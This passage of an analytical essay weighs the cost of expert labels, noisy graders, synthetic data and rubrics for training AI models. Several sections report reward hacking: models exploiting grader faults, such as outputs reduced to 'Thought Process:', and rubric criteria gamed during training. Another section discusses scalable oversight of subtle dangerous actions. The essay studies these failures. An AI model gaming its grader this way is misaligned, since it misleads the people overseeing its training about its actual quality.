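These results may differ because the models succeeded at different rates. The grader has many chances to accept a wrong answer when a model usually fails, and many chances to reject a correct one when it usually succeeds. With error-free grading, the fitted curves put the larger Qwen model at 61–68% on GSM8K and the smaller one at 40–53%, while the code model solved about 21% of its problems, an order that fits this explanation. The theory also fits, because it predicts that wrongful rejections do their damage late in training. If the grader never rejects a correct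 answer, ten times as much training eventually cuts the share of wrong answers a hundredfold. If it sometimes does, the same increase cuts that share only tenfold.

Frontier developers train on tasks their models often fail. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%. Suppose a model solves a task 5% of the time and makes 64 attempts, of which about three are correct and 61 are wrong. A grader that accepts 5% of wrong answers will reward another three, so about half the rewarded attempts will be wrong. A grader that rejects 5% of correct answers will miss a correct attempt on only about one such task in six. Experts checking graders for hard tasks should therefore look first for wrong answers that pass, which is the opposite of what Mitsuhashi and colleagues recommend.

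### Errors that more computing makes worse

All these experiments added errors at random, and a model can't learn to trigger a random error. Graders also make systematic errors, which a model can learn to trigger. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. In another, an AI grader gave too much credit for phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:".

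If a model can exploit a fault, further training gives it more practice at doing so. Extra computing can't replace the check that would have found the fault, and that check is worth more the longer the developer intends to train. In such cases, Erdil and colleagues are right that cheap tasks waste computing.

Spending on checking still needn't match spending on computing, because closing a loophole means fixing the grader, and the cost of that needn't grow with the number of rollouts. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for only $3.60. In another study, fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the expected wrongful rewards. A physician would need much longer to find out whether a rubric rewards dangerous advice, so the right amount to spend on checking probably depends more on the field than on the computing bill.

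### From small models to frontier training

Mitsuhashi and colleagues expect their findings to extend to larger models, but even small models differ widely in how much bad grading they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 75.9% on a mathematics benchmark when no rewards were inverted, and 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of questions were. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were inverted. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes such differences to earlier training, because a Llama model behaved much more like Qwen after it was trained on additional mathematical text.

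The training data for some Qwen models may also have included the test questions. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of each question, the model reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. If it had already memorized many of the answers, its progress is poor evidence about how a model learns something new from a faulty grader. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards raised the score, but the question matters because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a model use Qwen.

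Experiments on small models probably understate the danger of loopholes, because a model too weak to trigger a loophole can't exploit it. They are less informative about how much computing an expert hour can save. The models in the review rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and Gupta and Joshi found no study that uses an imperfect grader to train a model on long tasks involving tools. Erdil and colleagues calculated their $2,400 for long tasks of that kind.

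## Few careful labels or many cheap ones

A developer with a set budget for expert labels still has to decide how many to buy. At the working price, $170,000 pays for 1,000 one-hour checks or 12,000 five-minute checks. Suppose one answer in ten contains a two-hour flaw. By the search formula, the one-hour checks would find 39 flaws and the five-minute checks 49. But 9.6% of the five-minute labels would be wrong, compared with 6.1% of the one-hour labels, and an answer that passed a five-minute check would be hardly more likely to be sound than an unchecked one. This calculation also ignores the time it takes to read each case, which would count further against short checks.

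Second opinions raise the same question, since three physicians can vote on one answer or each label a different one. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that a developer who is comparing the accuracy of two classifiers (programs that sort items into two groups) and can collect a fixed number of noisy labels should get one label each for as many items as possible. The theorem doesn't cover training classifiers, and it doesn't help with a blind spot that all the physicians share.

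### The price of a good label

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued for few, expensive labels in his 2024 essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. A developer has to choose how much human labour to spend on each of an AI system's actions, and that choice determines how subtle a flaw it can catch. Some actions might be so subtle that checking one would exhaust the project's budget, and Shlegeris concedes that for those it makes no difference whether the check is unaffordable or impossible.

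He thinks much of the risk comes from early transformative models that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a model could hide a dangerous action from a developer that spent its entire budget checking that action, but very plausible that the action would get past a check of ordinary length.

A fixed budget allows longer ordinary checks when a model has higher *sample efficiency*, meaning that it learns more from each example and so needs fewer. Shlegeris argues that if larger models are more sample-efficient, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels and pay far more for each. In the earlier example of a $100 million budget and 140,000 tasks, each task got 4.2 hours of checking, enough to find 19% of twenty-hour flaws. If a model needed only 14,000 tasks, the same budget would allow 42 hours for each, enough to find 88%.

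A 42-hour check takes one person more than a week, though. Shlegeris distinguishes throughput, the number of labels a budget buys, from latency, the wait for each label. Late labels hurt training that updates the model as they arrive, and AI agents get less done while they wait for approval. He compares slow labeling to developing jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Researchers can develop them, but each one takes so long that they can't change the model and quickly judge a new batch of its actions.

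One reader of the essay asked what it would mean to understand a single action, since an AI's left turn in a maze makes sense only as part of a route. A reply gave the example of an AI that fixes a bug and submits the code. A reviewer can read the code, the tests and the record of the AI's work, then rate the change and look for security holes. Another reply suggested that for the maze it is probably enough to judge where the AI ends up and what it took to get there.

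A reviewer needs to be able to tell how good the AI's answer is, but doesn't have to know the best answer. For example, a nephrologist can reject a dose of 780 mEq without being sure whether 130 or 150 would be ideal.

Another commenter accepted the argument about cost but brought up obfuscated arguments, which have so many steps that a flaw can be impossible to find. Extra hours of checking may not help much with these, which limits Shlegeris's view. This problem matters less for a medical answer of a few paragraphs than for a large codebase.

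### An early measurement

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured the trade-off on standard language tests, which they turned into yes-or-no problems, such as whether an answer to a science question is right. A small model with half a billion parameters supplied weak labels, and the tests' answer keys supplied good ones. They trained Llama-3 8B first on the weak labels and then on the good ones.

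A good label is priced at $1 and a weak one at $0.10, in a made-up currency. The table's last column converts each budget to real dollars, assuming a good label takes an expert one hour. The accuracies are averages over three of the tests, and guessing would score 50%.

| Budget | Weak labels as a share of all labels | Weak labels as a share of spending | Best accuracy | Budget at $170 per good label |
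|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 100% | 60% | $2,900 |
| $65 | 100% | 100% | 70% | $11,000 |
| $257 | 90% | about half | 77% | $44,000 |
| $1,025 | 30% | about 4% | 82% | $174,000 |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0% | 87% | $696,000 |

Mallen and Belrose describe three budget ranges. With up to about $64, a developer can't afford enough good labels to teach the model much, so it should spend the whole budget on weak ones. Between $256 and roughly $1,000, it can afford enough weak labels that more of them add little, and it does best to spend the rest on good ones. Above that, it can buy enough good labels to do without weak ones.

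The relative price of the labels also matters. When weak labels cost half as much as good ones, the best mixture for $257 reached only 63%, and good labels alone were already best at $1,025.

Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, between 256 and 1,024 good examples brought out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably do so for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts. Mallen and Belrose call this result weak evidence, because GPT-4o-mini's earlier post-training may have made the test unusually easy for it.

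These results fit Shlegeris's idea, but they are about *elicitation*, getting a model to use knowledge it already has. A few dozen labels can show a model that the task is to judge whether an answer is true, but they can't teach it acid–base chemistry it never learned. The experiments also reached accuracies well below the 99% that a developer might want from a medical model, so they don't show whether the last few percentage points take many more labels or only better ones.

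### When nobody has the answer key

Mallen and Belrose could buy perfect labels at a fixed price because their tests came with answers. A developer working on hard medical or legal questions has only experts' opinions, and a label that costs ten times as much may contain the same mistake as a cheaper one. Without true answers for a test set, the developer also can't measure accuracy, so it can't tell which of the three regimes it is in.

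Cheap labels are useful in these experiments because the model can learn the intended task even when many labels are wrong. Relying on them becomes risky if the labels fit another pattern better than they fit the truth. For example, if hurried checkers tend to approve answers that sound confident, a model trained on their labels may learn to judge confidence instead of correctness, and buying more of these labels would only reinforce this.

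*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures in methods that use no labels or only labels for easy problems. On political claims, most methods picked up a claim's political leaning instead of its truth, although the prompt was about truth. When the researchers added irrelevant differences in punctuation or tense to school mathematics problems, the methods also got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

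They also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods were often at least as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. None did reliably well across all the tests.

Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, which Mallen and Belrose used, so their results don't show that the three regimes fail to hold. But the results do show why success on problems with answer keys is weak evidence about problems without them. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method used where nobody knows the answers could be inadequate without anyone noticing until it failed badly. A few very careful expert labels would be valuable for testing such a method, even if there were too few to train on.

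### Human data at $1.30, synthetic data at a cent or two

Most earlier comparisons of human and AI-generated data used equal numbers of examples. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two at equal cost. They trained three open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on pairs of answers labelled to show which was better. The tasks were giving helpful replies and summarising Reddit posts.

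A human-labelled pair cost an estimated $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. For synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model voted 32 times on which answer was better. A synthetic pair cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. Nearly all of that was for the voting, so judging the answers cost more than writing them even when models did both.

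The budgets for both kinds of data were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, and human data also had a $13,000 budget, enough for 10,000 pairs. An AI judge then compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers. A model's win rate is the share of its answers that the judge preferred to the reference answers.

On helpfulness, the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data produced most of the improvement, and further spending added little. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000. Models trained on up to $1,000 of HelpSteer3, the best human dataset, stayed close to where they started. At $13,000, human data overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

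On summaries, the results from human data never caught up. Qwen won 41% of comparisons before any training, 20% after training on $300 of human data and 53% after $15,600. The researchers suspect that a small amount of training damaged an ability the model already had.

Much of the gap at equal cost comes from the number of examples. $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs, while $100 buys about 9,800 synthetic pairs for helpfulness, nearly as many as $13,000 would buy with human labels. A developer that needs thousands of examples to change a model's behaviour will therefore struggle to buy enough human data on a small budget, however good the labels are.

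Banerjee and colleagues found that nearly every mixture of human and synthetic data did worse on average than the better source alone. With $13,000 to spend, they put between 95% and 99% of the money into human data. Synthetic data is so cheap that a 5% share still bought about 64,000 helpfulness pairs, compared with 9,500 human ones. For Llama's summaries, mixtures won 52–56% of comparisons, while human data alone won 59% and synthetic data alone won 72%.

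This seems to contradict Mallen and Belrose, who found a range of budgets where a mixture was best. The order of training may explain the difference. Mallen and Belrose trained on weak labels first and good ones afterwards, so the good labels could correct what the model had learned from the weak ones. Banerjee and colleagues mixed both sources in a single run, and in some mixtures the synthetic examples heavily outnumbered the human ones. They leave open whether a small amount of carefully targeted human data could raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping.

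Human data also varied widely in quality. One dataset inferred people's preferences from Reddit votes, which depend on humor and visibility as well as helpfulness. Models trained on it performed worse than their untrained baselines.

The experiment is a poor guide to expert labels. At the working price, $1.30 pays for 28 seconds of an expert's time, and the tasks did not require a professional. The trained models and the model that wrote the synthetic data were all small. A stronger model writing the data might lead to a higher plateau, or to the same plateau at a different cost.

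The results are somewhat less certain because they rely on an AI judge. Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task and agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summary ones. The judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

For summaries, the judge's instructions put format and conciseness ahead of coverage and accuracy. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on human data. Banerjee and colleagues take the shorter outputs as evidence that length alone doesn't explain the result, but brevity could be an advantage under those instructions and could account for some of the gap on summaries.

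For expert work, the plateau matters more than the low price. Banerjee and colleagues think the quality of the synthetic data determines the plateau. If neither the model that writes the examples nor the one that judges them detects a doubtful base deficit, another 100,000 examples won't train a model to detect it. An expert's rubric could help an AI grader do better, but someone would first have to know about the flaw.

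### Choosing which labels to buy

A developer can also make each label more useful by choosing carefully what to label. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), which summarises work by Google, reports that 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 crowd labels. The experts worked in five or six rounds and concentrated on borderline cases that were difficult for the model. The resulting 3.25-billion-parameter model agreed with experts 55–65% better than one trained on the crowd labels.

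At Banerjee and colleagues' $1.30 per label, the crowd labels would have cost $130,000. The same money would pay for 450 expert labels at $289 each, or 1.7 hours of checking per label at the working price. The comparison favours experts somewhat, because success was measured by agreement with experts. The reduction in labels here is between 220-fold and 400-fold, and the 10,000-fold figure in the title is a claim about production systems.

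*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to choose which answers to compare. Standard training from preferences collects all the comparisons before training on them. This method updates the model after every batch of 64 and picks the next comparisons using estimates of how uncertain its reward predictions are. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match standard training on 200,000.

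If an expert spent an hour on each comparison, 200,000 comparisons would cost $34 million and 20,000 would cost $3.4 million. A developer that chose the smaller set could save the difference or use it to have experts spend ten hours on each comparison.

Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate to a 1,000-fold saving at a million comparisons. Their experiment used a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of people. The model had learned from real human feedback, but it answered immediately. Shlegeris's concern about latency would apply to real experts, because the method waits for each batch of comparisons before updating, and 20,000 comparisons make about 310 batches. Even with 64 experts working in parallel for an hour per batch, the run would take nearly eight working weeks.

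### How much one verdict can teach

However carefully an expert checks an answer, a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If the model succeeds with probability p, the most that a verdict can convey on average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A yes-or-no verdict can provide at most one bit of information on average when both outcomes are equally likely. That limit falls to 0.29 bits when one outcome has a 95% chance and to 0.08 bits when it has a 99% chance, so the model learns little from a verdict that was expected. Spending an hour on the check instead of five minutes makes the verdict more reliable but can't raise the limit.

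The philosopher Toby Ord uses this limit in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining on text. In pretraining, the model gets the correct next token after every prediction, which Ord estimates provides up to 16 bits early on and about 3 bits for most of the training. In reinforcement learning, the model may generate 10,000 tokens, or more than a million on long tasks, before it gets its single bit. Ord concludes that for long tasks, reinforcement learning provides about a millionth as much information per unit of computing.

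Ord warns against reading too much into these limits. A model may not absorb all the information in ordinary text, and much of that information is of little use, whereas success or failure is nearly always relevant. His calculation is also about computing rather than expert time, and an automatic grader can deliver millions of verdicts without using more of an expert's time. The limits matter most when an expert has to produce each verdict.

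Partial credit can provide more information than a pass/fail grade. The seven-item rubric for the bicarbonate question could in principle provide up to seven bits if the grader reported each item separately, though fewer if some items tend to pass or fail together. Adding the items into one score loses some of that information. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

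A written correction can convey far more than a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose an answer is wrong for one of 1,000 equally likely reasons. Identifying the reason would take at least ten such verdicts, even with perfectly chosen questions, but an expert can name it in a sentence, as a nephrologist could with the doubtful base deficit. At Ord's three bits per token, a 30-token correction would contain about 90 bits, although many of them would concern wording rather than medicine.

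A correction usually costs little extra, because the expert has already found the flaw. Five more minutes of writing would add $14 to a $170 check. The developer still needs a training method that can use the text, for example by turning it into a demonstration or a new rubric item. Baseten's *Teach the why, not just the what* (2025) claims that training on the reasons behind evaluations achieves the same performance with a third to a fifth as many examples. Baseten is a vendor, so independent tests would be stronger evidence than its own figures.

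### The case for expecting models to need many examples

In his 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that sample efficiency has improved much in recent years. He thinks models have become more capable mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and rubrics and explain their reasoning. Data vendors advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files.

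Patel compares this with human learning. A person encounters perhaps 200 million words by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He doesn't think a head start from evolution accounts for the difference, because the genome is too small to store anything like a trained model. He adds that a head start wouldn't explain why an already trained model needs so much data for each new skill, when an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

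Nor does he expect bigger models to close the gap. In the standard scaling law for a model's first training, the prediction error is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data and the other symbols are constants. Making N infinite removes only the middle term. If the model previously had the best balance of size and data for its computing budget, it could then reach the same error with less data, by a factor of

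(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The published exponents, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, give a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. He estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient.

The limit from this calculation doesn't directly apply to savings in post-training, where the model has already learned a great deal. Mallen and Belrose needed far fewer labels to draw out what their larger models had learned. Patel's figure of hundreds of experts per skill reflects how much data developers find worth buying, which may be more than a model needs.

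Reinforcement learning experiments give some support to both sides. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and larger models learned more from the same number of problems. Reusing each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but reusing it 100 times led to overfitting. On a fixed budget, a developer that bought a twenty-fifth as many problems could spend 25 times as much on checking each one.

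But the efficiency gains from greater size shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. The models also improved mainly at mathematics. They got only marginally better at writing code and answering science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. If skills transfer this poorly at the frontier, a developer may need only a few labels per skill but have to buy them for thousands of skills.

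Patel thinks developers can profit despite the inefficiency, because a model that learns a common task can use the skill in billions of sessions. Developers can therefore afford to hire hundreds of experts in software or accounting. The cost is harder to recover for a rare inherited disorder, because it is spread over far fewer sessions, and there may not be hundreds of experts to hire.

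## Making one expert hour serve many outputs

Developers recover the cost of expert work over users' many sessions with the finished model. They can also spread that cost during training by having an expert write down a judgment once and using a computer to apply it to many outputs.

Suppose a physician spends eight hours writing and testing a rubric, and an AI grader applies it to 64 rollouts in each of five training runs. The physician's time comes to 90 seconds for each of the 320 rollouts, or $4.25 at the working price. If the physician instead spent ten minutes reading each rollout, the work would take 53 hours and cost about $9,100.

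The AI grader can add very little to the cost. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on about 320 prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria per prompt. Grading the run's roughly 12,800 rollouts cost about $12 in total, or about a tenth of a cent each. An expert's time costs about $12 for four minutes.

Reuse also explains why a developer might pay a specialist well for a handful of criteria. Tyler Cowen asked Brendan Foody why Mercor would pay a poet $150 an hour (*Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Conversations with Tyler, recorded October 2025). Foody answered that the poets teach a model something once and the model then applies it across billions of users.

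If the poet receives 65% of what the buyer pays, a rubric that takes eight hours to write costs the buyer about $1,850, or $5.77 for each of 320 rollouts. Hiring someone at half the rate would save $2.88 per rollout, but the saving isn't worth it if the cheaper writer leaves out an important criterion, because the omission affects all 320 scores.

The argument works only if the better-paid poet writes better criteria, and hourly rates are weak evidence of that. Foody admits that much of the difficulty is recognising a great poet. He wants his graders to agree to some extent, but not so much that unusual judgments disappear.

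### What the expert still decides

Foody considers rubrics, answer keys and unit tests the most valuable data, because a model can attempt the same problem many times and learn from the scores. For matters of taste that are hard to capture in a rubric, he suggests having people choose between two answers until the model learns their preferences.

A reward model is trained on choices of that kind. The expert decides which answer is better, and the model has to generalise to answers that nobody compared. If physicians prefer the answers that recommend 150 mEq of bicarbonate, and those answers are also longer, the model may learn to favour length. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models often pick up on length, formatting and annotators' biases, and need many comparisons. A physician also can't inspect the model and correct the dose. *CDRRM* (2026) calls the learned reward function a black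 box that predisposes training to reward hacking.

With a rubric, the physician chooses the criteria and their weights, and can read and edit them later. But the AI grader may misjudge a criterion, and the physician may have left one out.

A programmer who writes a test suite chooses the inputs and decides what a correct program should return for each. A program then applies the tests, so the remaining errors are in the tests. They may miss a fault or require something the task description doesn't include, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found.

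Formal proofs leave the expert even less to do. A mathematician or engineer states a claim in a formal language, and a program checks every step of any proof the model submits. The expert still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. Suppose an engineer wants proof that a program sorts lists, but states only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, and the checker will correctly accept a proof that it does.

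### HealthBench as stored judgment

OpenAI's HealthBench contains about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians for 5,000 conversations. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a dataset that needed hundreds of physicians. An AI grader applies the criteria, so a developer can score a new model without hiring a physician. As a grader, GPT-4.1 matches physicians' verdicts slightly better than the average physician does.

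That agreement doesn't show whether the physicians chose the right criteria, and there is some reason to doubt that they did. Tkachenko and colleagues, who work at Handshake's AI business, found that the example answers physicians wrote for HealthBench don't score highly under its own physician-written rubrics. Either the answers are mediocre or the criteria include things a good answer doesn't need. The team also dropped the chemistry tasks from another benchmark because some of the expert-written criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision.

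### Expert-written and model-written rubrics

Writing criteria by hand is expensive, so developers have a reason to let an AI model do it. Gunjal and colleagues got nearly equal results from physician-written rubrics and AI-written ones based on a reference answer, and their comparisons without rubrics help explain why. A model trained with an AI judge that only marked each answer from 1 to 10 scored 23.9% on HealthBench. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, so much of the expert's contribution may reach the model without any rubric.

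Tkachenko and colleagues compared the rubrics themselves. Their method has an AI model draft five rubrics for a task and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for gaps, partly by generating an answer intended to meet every criterion and having an AI reviewer list what that answer still lacks. Finally, it removes criteria that weak answers meet more often than strong ones, or that an evasive answer could meet.

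To test the method, they ranked eight models' answers to each task, once by the generated rubric and once by an expert's. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.43 across four benchmarks and was 0.39 on HealthBench. Two experts' rubrics wouldn't agree perfectly either, and rankings of eight answers are noisy, so the use of an AI model to write the rubric doesn't explain all of the shortfall from 1. But at 0.39, the two rubrics will often put a pair of medical answers in opposite order.

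Training on the generated rubrics raised a small Qwen model's HealthBench score by 20.5%, to a level 4.5% higher than with the best rival method. The experiment included no model trained on the physicians' own rubrics, so it can't show what those would have added. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics. Handshake benefits from that advice because it sells expert work, but other researchers have also found gaps that experts could fill.

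For *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated rubrics for AI agents on a five-point scale, giving model-written rubrics 4.1 for completeness and expert-designed ones 4.5. The model sometimes missed unusual cases, such as a website that limits how often an agent can send requests. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models capture some of the general intent of human-written medical rubrics but miss their fine-grained clinical criteria. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of agent safety, the human-revised rubrics were generally stricter than the AI-written versions, which suggests the revisers mainly tightened criteria that were too lenient or vague.

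A developer could therefore let a model write the first draft and pay the physician to add rare cases and tighten loose wording.

### What training does to a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated graders' mistakes from rubrics' omissions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one in others. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the answers again. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit and measured the share that all three frontier models rejected.

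| Prompts and grader | Agreement with the frontier models before training | New credits that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak grader | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical, strong grader | 92% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science, weak grader | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong grader | 92% | stayed at 19–28% |

A developer that measured the weak grader's 83% agreement rate before training might have considered it good enough. During training, though, the model learned to produce the kind of answer that this grader misjudged. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the scores the weak grader gave it kept rising.

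In about a third of the cases where a grader wrongly gave credit, the criterion asked for several things and the answer lacked one of them. Graders also wrongly credited claims that the answer only implied, or that were merely on the right topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the other, but the kinds of error occurred in similar proportions.

The bicarbonate rubric is open to the most common error. One item requires all four of the patient's weight, pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate, and a careless grader might give full credit for only three. A physician could split the item in a few minutes, and the fix would apply to the grading of every later rollout.

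A stronger grader can't penalise flaws that the rubric doesn't mention. The three frontier models chose the answers of the model trained with the strong grader over the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the medical rubrics. Without the rubrics, they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

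About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including specific content. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes one such criterion, which requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A model can meet it by adding a sentence, and may lose no points if the next sentence is false.

An AI model generated these rubrics, so physicians might do better. HealthBench suggests that they do somewhat better, since 76% of its weight rewards inclusion. Physicians probably also favor inclusion because listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

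Models seem particularly weak at writing penalties. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the AI-written "pitfall" criteria from their rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that writing useful pitfalls takes human intuition and expertise about how a model will fail. If so, an hour a physician spends identifying likely mistakes is worth more than an hour spent listing more required facts.

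Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and relied on AI judges, which may share blind spots. They also note that their evidence is correlational. The imbalance in the rubrics is a plausible cause of the decline, but they haven't tested whether correcting it would help.

### Omissions and revisions

Reusing an expert's work repeats what the expert missed as well as what the expert knew. Suppose 320 rollouts all contain a flaw that a physician notices 40% of the time. If the physician checked each rollout, with an independent chance of noticing the flaw each time, about 128 would lose points, which would still steer the model away from the flaw. If the physician instead wrote one rubric to grade all 320, with the same 40% chance of thinking of the flaw, there would be a 60% chance that no rollout lost points for it.

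The expected number of catches is the same in both cases, but a single gap in the rubric removes every penalty for the flaw. If the flaw also makes points easier to earn elsewhere, training will make it more common. Separate checks lose their advantage when the physician consistently misses the flaw.

The usual reply is that developers can revise a rubric as failures appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. It improved scores by up to eight percentage points over training only on human-written rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such revision reacts only to behaviour the model has already shown. It instead simulates reward hacking before training and repairs the rubric in advance. Both methods depend on an AI model to spot the problem, so they may miss a flaw that only a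 nephrologist would recognise.

Having experts revise the rubrics takes many hours when there are many tasks. The clinicians in the study by Shah and colleagues spent 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric. If reading some new rollouts and amending a rubric takes about as long, one round of revision for the earlier example of 140,000 tasks would take 41,000 hours and cost $7 million. Four rounds would cost $28 million, more than a quarter of the $100 million budget.

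A thorough revision costs much more. If the physician who spent eight hours on a rubric returns three times for two hours each, the rubric takes 14 hours and costs $2,380, which is still only $7.44 for each of 320 rollouts. But six hours of revision on all 140,000 tasks would take 840,000 hours, and the whole $100 million buys only 588,000. The developer would have to save thorough revisions for the rubrics most likely to be failing.

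Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that requires no expert time. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria during training. With the weak graders, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models' scores peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training.

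However, the measure can't detect what the rubric omits, because it uses the rubric as its standard. With the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though the frontier models preferred the untrained model's answers when judging without the rubric.

### AI assistance for the person checking

AI can also help an expert who still judges each output individually. An assistant that lists possible flaws shifts some of the expert's time from searching to checking. If an expert needs two hours on average to find a flaw unaided, and six minutes to confirm or dismiss a suggestion, the expert can check 20 suggestions in the time it takes to find the flaw alone. The assistant then saves time only if more than about one suggestion in 20 is right.

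The best-known early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and record what they had changed. The researchers then compared CriticGPT's critiques with those of other contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per review.

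In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT caught more of the deliberately inserted bugs than contractors did. For mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also raised many more false alarms and trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques were more thorough than contractors working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone. People with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

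McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, contractors who re-reviewed the answer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered its rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. If each second review took 50 minutes at the working price, finding a flawed answer would cost about $590 with CriticGPT and $2,400 without it. Most of these answers weren't code, so the real times may have been quite different. Some of the saving comes from reviewing only flagged answers.

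The code in these tests was short, and inserted bugs differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the improved labels. They warn that a critic could introduce consistent new biases, which might harm training even if reviewers catch more bugs.

The more recent trial of an assistant for court paperwork better shows how much people gain per hour. The time and accuracy figures in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* imply that reviewers with the assistant completed about 40% more correct reviews per hour. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by relying on it too much.

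In other trials, people had more trouble recognising bad advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people an AI model's two candidate answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but did not rise significantly where it was wrong. In those cases, they adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not.

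*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), compared people with an AI fact-checker at judging whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people's majority votes were right 71.3% of the time and the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

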